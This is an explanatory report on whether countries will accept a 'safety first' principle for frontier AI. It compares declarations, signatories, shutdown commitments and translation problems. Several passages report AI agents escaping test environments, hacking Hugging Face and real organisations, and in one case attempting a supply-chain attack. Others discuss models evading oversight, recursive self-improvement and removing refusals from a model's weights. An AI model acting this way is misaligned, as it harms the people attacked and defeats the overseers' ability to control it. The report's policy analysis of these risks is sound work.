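# Will Many Countries Accept That AI Must Put Safety First, and What Would a Shared Principle Require?

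## What "safety first" could mean, and who is asking for it

The safety principle in artificial intelligence (AI) governance is a shared statement that AI systems should be safe before their makers and users pursue other aims. Since 2023, governments have included versions of it in joint declarations, mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. By early December 2026, the United States and China, which lead the field, had signed none of the strongest versions. It remains unclear how many other countries will accept the principle and what accepting it would commit them to.

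The question reached heads of government in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July the American company OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. Its rivals Anthropic and Meta then reported break-ins by their own models. By mid-September several technology leaders wanted development to slow, while President Donald Trump called warnings that AI might destroy humanity "a hoax". On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (the September Call), backed by 20 countries, including their own, and the European Union.

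Singapore was one of them. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained the decision a day later, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Wong argued that safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders, and that governments must keep looking for practical ways to build common ground and involve more countries. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had made a similar point on 16 September. According to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026), he wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to agree on common guardrails, and thought it "absolutely essential to have everybody on board" at any future summit, including companies and scientists.

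Others have since made similar calls. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked UN member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). On 1 December, Hungary's technology minister urged the EU to initiate an international agreement (UA.News, *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*). Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt an AI agreement, the Manchester Compact, in November 2027.

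These officials are concerned about different absent countries. Guterres aimed his September appeal at the states whose companies build frontier models. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, worries about small states, which she says often get no chance to influence rules that affect them. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) gives a figure from Guterres that supports Mottley's concern. He said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion of AI. World leaders now show much more interest in the subject. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 135 leaders who raised AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017.

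### Four readings of the principle

Officials who agree that safety comes first can still disagree about what to do in a particular case. Suppose a company has trained a frontier model. It wants to sell access through its own servers and also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download and run a copy. An outside team has found that the model refuses to help with biological weapons and is very good at reading medical scans. But in two of several hundred trials, the model got around the limits of its test environment, and nobody can explain why. Hospitals in a dozen countries are waiting for the model, and a competitor will start selling a similar one within weeks.

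On the strictest reading, a developer must show that a model is safe before anyone may use it, much as a drug company must satisfy a regulator before selling a medicine. After two unexplained escapes, the company could neither open its servers nor publish the weights until someone found the cause, however long that took. Guterres came close to this position in Barbados, where, according to allAfrica, he told reporters that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety".

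Few governments have gone so far in writing. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories want mandatory testing before deployment, but they name no result that would stop a release. A duty to run a test is much weaker than a duty to pass it. Proof of safety is also hard to demand in practice, because evaluators can find a dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. Somebody therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough, and a regulator who sets the standard high enough would in effect ban frontier models.

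On a second reading, every developer takes a minimum set of precautions before a release but does not have to prove that it is safe. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports such a list, which Singapore's senior minister of state for digital development, Tan Kiat How, set out on 24 September. Tan wanted credible ways to evaluate models, agreement on when a model's abilities call for extra safeguards, and incident reporting, meaning that countries tell one another about serious AI failures. The extra safeguards might include limits on the tools a model can access, or logs of what it does. Tan did not want every country to regulate AI in the same way. Guterres proposed a similar starting point of agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, The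 Express Tribune, 2026).

Most such lists include independent evaluation, in which qualified people who do not work for the developer test its model. Some governments have set up AI safety or security institutes to do this. Britain and Japan each have one, and the American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These institutes test advanced models and develop testing methods, but their existence alone does not oblige a company to hand over a model.

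The imagined company does well under minimum safeguards. It has run its tests, and an outside team has examined the model. Once the company reports the two escapes, it may sell access and publish the weights the same day, because nothing on the list requires it to explain the escapes. A government that dislikes this outcome can press for another item on the list. It could also press for outright prohibitions, as the signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* did in 2025 when they urged states to agree on limits that no AI system or user may cross. Each addition makes the list more protective but probably means fewer governments will sign it.

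Other governments prefer to give safety and development equal weight. Strictly speaking, this drops the word "first", but it has a long record in the summit texts. In a UK government press release after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, described safety, innovation and inclusion as the shared goals of 27 nations and the EU. On this reading, an official would weigh two escapes in several hundred trials against the benefit of faster diagnosis. The official would probably allow a partial release, giving hospitals the model for reading scans without the ability to act on its own, while the company holds back the rest. But another official with the same facts might allow a full release, since "equal weight" does not specify how many delayed diagnoses equal one escape. This flexibility makes the principle easy to sign, but it also makes a breach very hard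 to prove.

Some officials care more about whether people stay in control of a model than about how it scores. They fear loss of control, meaning that people could no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In an interview published in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the AI industry to arms makers, saying that governments would have stepped in if three heads of military companies had said they were losing control of their products. Under this reading, the company may sell access to the imagined model through its own servers if it can show that it can cut the model off there, even if it escapes. It may not publish the weights, because nobody can recall a copy that a stranger has downloaded.

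Supporters of human control disagree about who should be able to shut down an AI model. In the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November, developers promise mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control". The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced in the US Congress, would also leave that power with developers. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the bill as requiring frontier companies to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down a model in an emergency. Mottley wants Barbados to have that power too. She argued at the November summit that a government that buys access to a model should be able to end it, as a condition of sale.

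Human control also does not guarantee safety, because a model that obeys its operators perfectly is still dangerous if they are criminals. The Paris signatories therefore list misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons alongside loss of control.

Real declarations mix these readings. One sentence of the September Call commits the signatories to human direction, oversight and control, while the demands on companies amount to minimum safeguards. The leaders also include a development clause, saying that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. A prime minister can sign with any of the three in mind, so the signature alone does not show whether that government would let the imagined company publish its weights.

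### Safety, security and the word *anquan*

Translation adds another ambiguity, because Chinese speakers ordinarily use one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, as in *shipin anquan* (food safety) and *guojia anquan* (national security). English speakers in this field usually separate safety, which is protection from harm caused by a system's own faults or behaviour, from security, which is protection from attack or theft. A Chinese official who accepts a sentence about "AI *anquan*" may be using the word in an ordinary sense to mean protection from a model that escapes its operators, a hacker who steals one, or online content that the state regards as a threat to itself.

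A translator who turns the sentence into English then has to choose between "safety", which can make the promise look narrower than the Chinese side intended, and "security", which can make it look like a promise about espionage and national defence. Translation into Chinese can also lose a distinction, since an English text on "safety and security" may come out with a single noun where its drafters meant two. The same problem can arise in French. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the English version on the French presidency's website, has both nouns in its title, while the French version has only *sécurité*.

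The difference between safety and security affects which countries count as supporters. On 16 November the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) says the declaration is about protecting sensitive technologies, supply chains and the critical infrastructure beneath AI systems. In English, that is security, and a state can fully carry out the declaration without testing any model for dangerous behaviour. In Chinese, however, both the San Francisco and the Paris texts are naturally described as agreements on AI *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security, so a careless count would include the United States among the signatories of a safety principle.

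The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that Støre offered as a model for AI oversight, already separates safety from security in its Chinese documents, using *anquan* for nuclear safety and *anbao* (安保) for nuclear security. AI negotiators could do the same. They could also rely less on the word "safety" and more on describing required actions, because "the developer must be able to shut the model down" is hard to mistranslate. Guterres seems to have seen the need for shared terms, since WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) lists common terminology among the things he hoped the Barbados summit would advance.

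### A ladder of acceptance

However governments interpret the principle, they can accept it to different degrees. From weakest to strongest, they can sign a text, repeat the principle in national policy, write it into law, and keep to it when doing so requires sacrifices.

Signing is the lowest level of acceptance. Nearly all the international texts on frontier AI are soft law, meaning written commitments that states or companies sign but no court enforces. The September Call creates no UN agency and no mandatory global testing regime (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Before the Barbados summit, Gill said of the framework Guterres wants, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". The French group CeSIA complained that the Paris text lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Soft law is still useful because governments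 can agree on it in weeks, and critics can quote a state's commitment back to it.

A government reaches the next rung when it repeats the commitment at home, in a national strategy, a ministry's instructions or a budget. Tan's speech, three days after the September Call, is a weak example, and an institute with staff and money is a stronger one. Many signatories will find this rung hard to reach even if they are sincere, because they lack the capacity. Gill, citing the World Bank's World Development Report, noted that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A ministry that endorses incident reporting can do little with the reports if it has nobody to read them.

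Law is the third rung, and countries do not always reach it through the first two. The US government has not joined the September Call, but California and New York have passed frontier AI laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a developer's proposal to write such state laws into federal law and then bar states from legislating separately. Bills do not count until they pass, so Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act does not yet count. It would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches or safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, but Lieu's office describes it as still only a proposal.

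The top rung, keeping the principle even when it requires a sacrifice, is the hardest to observe, because a government reaches it only when safety conflicts with something else it wants. A state with no frontier developer of its own gives up little by signing. It would give up more under the rule President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed to the Barbados summit by video, that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles before they get access to markets. A government that applied this rule would have to turn away a useful model from a company that refused, and explain the decision to the hospitals waiting for it. If the company is the country's own and a foreign competitor is already selling, the country would also lose jobs, tax revenue and perhaps a lead in the technology.

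## What governments have signed since 2023

Signing is the only one of these rungs that produces a public list of names, so it is the easiest to count. The table lists the main texts in which states have accepted some version of the safety principle. Signatory counts are from adoption or launch unless the table gives another date. It excludes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted since 2025, and American-led partnership statements such as the San Francisco Declaration.

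| Text | Date | Signatories | United States | China | Words on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019, revised May 2024 | 47 at the revision, including the EU | Yes | No | Systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle" |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety |
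| General Assembly resolution 78/265 | March 2024 | All 193 UN members, without a vote | Yes, as lead sponsor | Yes, as co-sponsor | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Names severe risks, including models that evade human oversight |
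| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | Yes | Safety in a list with openness, inclusion, transparency and ethics |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Secure and trustworthy AI as one theme among several |
| September Call | 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the EU | No | No | AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" |
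| Paris Declaration | 9 November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | No | No | "Strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" |

The AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, already contained much of today's safety language before the present alarm about AI. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. China does not belong to the OECD and has not adhered to its principles, but it accepted very similar ones in June 2019 as a member of the G20.

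In November 2023, Britain gathered 28 countries, itself included, and the EU at Bletchley Park to discuss frontier AI. They agreed, in the words of a UK government release, that "substantial risks" might come from deliberate misuse or from unintended problems of control. Computer Weekly reported that the signatories also wanted attention to human rights, fairness, privacy and bias, and saw significant risks in the everyday uses of AI. In the passages that IT-Online's *World leaders agree to drive responsible AI* (2023) reproduces, the governments place a special responsibility on frontier developers but only "encourage" them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The United States and China both signed, and they have not since both signed a text that asks more of developers.

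Four months later the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, drafted by the United States and co-sponsored by more than 120 countries, including China. It covers only non-military AI, and most of it concerns development and access for poorer countries. In its one firm sentence, members call on one another to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which shows that no state objected but not that all 193 members actively supported it.

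At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a small group of leaders signed a general declaration about safety, innovation and inclusion. The next day, ministers from 27 countries signed a more specific statement describing dangers such as a model that helps someone build a chemical or biological weapon, deceives its overseers, or copies itself without permission. They also agreed to work on the thresholds at which such risks become severe. China had signed the declaration at Bletchley but did not sign the ministers' statement. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, separately signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.

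At the Paris summit of February 2025, China signed the statement while the United States and Britain refused, reversing the earlier line-up. The statement was mostly about inclusive and sustainable AI. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. A year later, all three countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, a voluntary text largely about spreading AI's benefits.

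### What the September Call asks for

The September Call, a short statement with 22 signatories, opens with the summer's break-ins and the warnings from scientists and executives. It then states the principle of human direction, oversight and control, and adds that people must develop and use AI in line with international law. It doesn't define direction, oversight or control. On an ordinary reading, direction means that people set a system's goals, oversight means that they can see what it is doing, and control means that they can step in and stop it. A company could provide any one of these without the other two.

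Their demands go to three audiences. Companies are to develop "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". The word "mandatory" appears in a list of things companies should put into their own protocols, and no signatory promises to pass a law. One government could therefore cite the sentence in support of a licensing bill, while another could treat it as a request that companies bind themselves.

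The leaders also want qualified evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks". An evaluator who can only send questions to the finished product, as a customer does, sees how the model behaves with the company's filters in place. With deeper access, the evaluator can test a version without the filters, read the reasoning the model writes before it answers, or examine the weights. The Call sets no minimum level of access and provides no way to settle disputes between evaluators and companies over how much is sufficient.

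The demand for testing before deployment does not make the tests themselves safe, unless a company chooses to cover test safety in its protocol. According to The Straits Times, the break-ins that prompted the Call happened during testing, before any release.

The leaders want governments and regional organisations to adopt common standards, more transparency, and "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They do not say what makes an incident serious, who should receive the report, or how soon. Moran's bill in the US Congress, by comparison, specifies both the recipient and the deadline. The leaders also want governments to ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. This is a practical promise to states that have no testing institute, although the leaders committed no money to it.

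The leaders' most ambitious demand is that UN members build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification (ways for one party to check that another is keeping a commitment), and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such a threshold is a level of ability agreed beforehand, such as being able to break into well-defended computer networks unaided. The Hindustan Times noted that the leaders left the thresholds for later negotiation.

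News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution with the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the Call describes a weaker body. The atomic agency sends its own inspectors into nuclear plants under agreements that bind the states concerned, and its board can refer a breach to the UN Security Council. The institution in the Call would "enable" verification, which might mean only publishing methods for others to use. It would hold a meeting after a threshold was crossed, but it would have no power to halt anything. The leaders asked UN members only to explore the idea, and Guterres used the same cautious wording when he welcomed the Call, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) shows.

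Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that societies are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He says the EU and the United States could instead enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison and their firms with fines in the billions. His point about speed is strong, but his argument is weaker for countries such as Kenya or Iceland, which have no frontier company to prosecute and would have to rely on Washington and Brussels.

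### Who signed, and who came later

The press has given the number of signatories as 20, 21 and 22, and each figure is correct, depending on whether it counts countries, countries plus the EU, or leaders. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The Paris Declaration is also open to new signatories, like the Call, but has a different mix of signatories.

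| Region | September Call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, and the EU | Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway, the United Kingdom |
| Middle East and Türkiye | Bahrain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates | Bahrain |
| Rest of Asia | Kazakhstan, Singapore | Japan |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa | Sierra Leone |
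| North America | Canada | Canada |
| Oceania | Australia | None |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | None | None |

More than half of the countries that signed the Call are European. India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil did not sign at launch, and neither did any other state in Latin America or the Caribbean, although Barbados hosted the November summit on the same subject.

Interest in the Call has grown since its launch. On 28 October Støre and Stubb held an online meeting about it, and according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, leaders from 31 countries took part. Attending did not amount to signing, but at least 11 of those countries were not launch signatories. Experts from interested states are now to study how to make AI safer and to discuss possible international mechanisms. Romania was one of the newcomers. Its foreign minister, Dan Neculăescu, wrote in an English post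 quoted in Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) that AI was "now a core foreign policy and security issue". His ministry stressed cyberattacks, disinformation and the military uses of AI, a much wider set of issues than the concern about escaping models that prompted the Call.

Australia had different reasons for signing. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was in New York to campaign for a seat on the UN Security Council, and argued that middle-sized nations should have more say in the global response to AI. Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026) reports that he also wanted the United States and China to agree a pact on AI similar to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. For such a government, signing is partly a way to press the two powers to negotiate, and it has few drawbacks at home.

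### What the Paris Declaration commits its signatories to

The Paris Declaration came from a meeting Macron convened on 9 November to follow up on talks between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), about fifty people took part, some by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The French presidency presented it as the first declaration of its kind to contain commitments by companies in the sector. That overstates its novelty, since companies had already made promises in Seoul, but here governments and companies signed the same text.

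The signatories first commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want shared technical standards and testing tools, and intend to use the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies that the United States helped to found in 2024. Their most concrete promise is to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository, which "could" hold testing protocols, benchmarks and stress-test results. If they do this, a ministry in Freetown could compare two models without testing either. But the company or the evaluating government can decide which results are too sensitive to publish, and findings about weapons or hacking usually will be.

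The second commitment covers responsibility, and its wording is stronger for some parties than for others. Everyone promises to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, which requires nothing in a country without such standards. Policymakers only "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already allows outside testing on its own terms can sign without changing those terms.

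The shutdown promise is stronger. It covers models in training and in internal use before release, which the September Call's testing demand does not. Developers also "acknowledge" the danger of abliteration, a technique that removes a model's trained refusals by editing its weights, but they promise nothing specific about it because the same sentence protects the benefits of publishing weights for research and innovation. The signatories Hugging Face, Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs all distribute open-weight models. The developers accept the importance of monitoring new capabilities as they emerge and of protecting their own researchers who report problems.

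Under the third commitment, governments and companies are to share information and give early warning. They see value in classifying incidents the same way and in exchanging timely reports on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and on warning signs that precede serious harm. The signatories agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which is far less than the institution in the September Call. Governments make one firm promise, which is to offer confidential channels through which company employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

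Counts of the signatories differ because governments published different lists. BetaKit, a Canadian technology site, and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) both gave six governments and ten companies. A note on the Canadian page says the statement "is being updated". The Dutch government published its version a day later, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting one company, Japan's Sakana AI. The Canadian page also names four civil-society signatories, among them LawZero, the organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The figures used here, nine governments and nine companies, are from the Dutch list.

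The versions also differ in wording. In the Canadian version, the signatories see an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch and French versions add "and verification", probably because Canada published an earlier draft. The addition matters less than it might, since none of the three commitments commits the signatories to verification.

Google and Meta signed in Seoul, but neither they nor any Chinese developer appears on either Paris list. The French presidency set no timetable and no penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, shares CeSIA's complaint about the lack of enforcement and wants regulators to follow up on the commitments.

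### Signing one text and not another

Twenty-four countries and the EU have signed at least one of the two autumn texts. Only five countries have signed both: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Fifteen others, including Germany and Singapore, signed only the September Call, and none of them attended Macron's meeting. Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone signed only the Paris text.

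The four governments that signed only in Paris had all seen the September Call, since the Paris Declaration cites it as groundwork, but they did not endorse the Call's international institution. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, came closest to giving a reason. According to Libnanews, Takaichi offered the expertise of Japan's AI safety institute and said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. That position is compatible with shared testing methods but hard to reconcile with a global standard-setter.

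Britain's absence from the Call is harder to explain. It may prefer to lead its own effort, the Manchester Compact. Three days after the Paris meeting, British and Norwegian ministers issued a statement that describes their initiatives as separate projects that could reinforce each other. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* also provides for their institutes to exchange testing and evaluation methods, so the two governments are already doing some of what the Call asks for without Britain's signature.

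The more specific texts in the table mostly have fewer signatories. Every UN member let the General Assembly resolution pass. The New Delhi text was signed by 88 countries and organisations, and the 2025 Paris summit text by about 60. Both treat safety as one good thing among many. Twenty countries signed the September Call, which includes demands on companies and a possible new institution. Nine signed the Paris Declaration, which includes promises on shutdown and whistleblowers. Governments can sign a mild text without changing anything, and each can interpret it to fit its own policy.

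Governments have not always accepted vague texts more readily than specific ones, however. At Seoul, 10 countries backed the general declaration and 27 backed the more specific ministerial statement. The United States accepted that specific statement in May 2024 and refused a much vaguer one in Paris nine months later, a reversal that the presidential election in between can explain. Britain refused the Paris statement partly because it was too vague, then signed a more demanding text in 2026. China comes closest to following the pattern. It signed broad texts at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but did not join the Seoul statement or either text of autumn 2026.

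Many of the totals also depend on who was invited. Bletchley had 28 countries because Britain invited 28. Ten of them later signed the September Call at launch. The other ten countries behind the Call, including Norway, Finland and South Africa, did not sign at Bletchley because they were not there. The nine signatories of the Paris Declaration are the host and the eight other governments whose heads of state or government joined the meeting. The US Treasury secretary also took part, but the United States did not sign.

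## The case for agreeing on safety first now

The governments behind these texts disagree about new institutions, but they give much the same reasons for wanting an agreement soon. An AI system in one country can harm people in another, so no government can fully protect its citizens by itself. A national law binds only some of the competing developers, and each developer may cut safeguards because it fears that the others will, which officials call a race to the bottom. If governments wait to agree until a model has permanently escaped human control, they will be too late to prevent it.

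Guterres made most of this argument on 16 September. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he also rejected the idea that companies could solve the problem by slowing down on their own, because isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied pauses would leave the danger in place.

Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November the UN chief cited aviation, medicine and nuclear energy to the Security Council as precedents, arguing that people trust them because governments held the makers to account. The comparison is imperfect because airline regulators learned much of what they know from crashes and could change the rules before the next flight, whereas officials who fear losing control of AI doubt that they would get a second chance. They therefore want the rules first.

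EU rules already require companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of a model. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, points out in Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială* that the rest of the world has no equivalent duty.

Britain ran into a different gap in September. Its AI Security Institute usually tests new models before their release. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their latest models from foreign testers until American officials had examined them. Anthropic had already told the institute that nobody outside the United States had access to another model, Mythos 5.1. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but others decided when it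 got access.

The EU ministers who spoke on 1 December were reacting to a new essay by Amodei that again called for slower frontier development and proposed several laws. Anthropic had also announced that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the mathematics beneath two encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, was the most direct. He wanted the EU to initiate an international agreement, and in Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* he argues that governments must act when the head of even one frontier laboratory publishes such an essay. Støre's comparison with arms makers also assumes that a maker's own alarm is reason enough to step in. Hungary had earlier proposed requiring independent evaluators inside frontier laboratories.

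Anne Le Hénanff, France's digital minister, said some parts of the world see AI safety as their business and not Europe's, and she rejected that view. Her colleagues were less focused on a pact. UA.News reports that Estonia's minister wanted a global understanding of AI propaganda and autonomous weapons, Poland's wanted investment and an automated response to cyberattacks, and Germany's wanted Europe to catch up with the leading developers. The German minister, Karsten Wildberger, had told Politico in September that he wanted an AI safety body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, so a government can want both. But on 1 December the EU had no common position on a treaty.

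### The evidence they cite

Supporters of early agreement most often cite the summer's escapes. The Hugging Face break-in grew out of an OpenAI test of the hacking skills of hundreds of agents. Outside researchers needed AI to analyse the episode because there was so much activity to read, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026). Anthropic then found that three of its models had attacked three organisations during tests it had been running since April.

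The AI Security Institute reports on its blog that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during one of its routine cyber tests. The activity began on 25 July and staff noticed it three days later. According to Philenews' *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, the institute reviewed 122 test runs and found such behaviour in 10. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these and an OpenAI model for the rest. In one case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install.

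This case supports the cross-border argument because the models were American, the tester was British, and the agents could reach people anywhere. It also shows that an expert public body can miss an escape for three days. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, since the agents were in hacking tests and had been told to attack something. None of the summer's cases involved a model that people could not stop.

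On 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July, about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better one, which builds a better one again, without people doing the work. Burnham's office published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* the next day, and Burnham read its conclusion to a parliamentary committee. As quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

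Their reasons come largely from inside the companies. According to Inc. Russia, Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. But Anthropic had not yet seen a fully autonomous process for developing a model.

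The directors think even partial automation of AI research is dangerous. Once agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, a company has to rely on other AI systems to check the work. A mistake those systems miss can then affect the next generation of models, which will do more of the research that follows. Outsiders may not notice, because companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some.

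The directors acknowledge in the letter that they do not know when research will speed up or by how much. They say that shortages of computing power and new training data, or the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow it. Many of the letter's figures are the developers' own estimates.

Burnham also told the committee that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which had to take services offline, and that Britain's cyber security agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that he gave no breakdown of the reports and that investigators had not established who was responsible for the attack. These cases of people misusing AI support controls on access and better cyber defence,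 but they provide little evidence about whether a model can escape its makers.

Guterres relies on a source that is less tied to any one government or company. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members. The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) introduces Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as the panel's co-chairs. In a preliminary report on 1 July, the panel concluded that AI is improving quickly, especially at reasoning, coding and science. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*, the risks it identified include misinformation, discrimination, loss of privacy, cyberattacks and a possible "superintelligence" that people would struggle to control. Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns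 against 'race on safety'* also lists harm to users' mental health.

Loss of control is only one item on that list, so the July report supports the claim that AI needs common rules better than the claim that frontier safety must come before everything else. The panel followed up in September with a short brief on safety and the loss of human control, which ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* mentions. Its main value to Guterres may be diplomatic. A minister in Nairobi or Jakarta who distrusts figures from Anthropic or a British institute can use evidence from a body that every UN member helped create.

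### The race to the bottom as a game

More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies said in a July letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that each company "and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, writes in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally, so they must coordinate.

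A simple game shows what coordination would have to achieve. Suppose two countries, each with a frontier developer, choose at the same time whether to be careful or to rush. A careful country tests its models fully and holds back any that fail. The table gives one country's payoff for each combination of choices, and the other country's payoffs work the same way. Higher is better, and the payoffs account for the chance of a disaster. Game theorists call the two versions of the game an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma.

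| Its own choice | Assurance game: rival careful | Assurance game: rival rushes | Prisoner's dilemma: rival careful | Prisoner's dilemma: rival rushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
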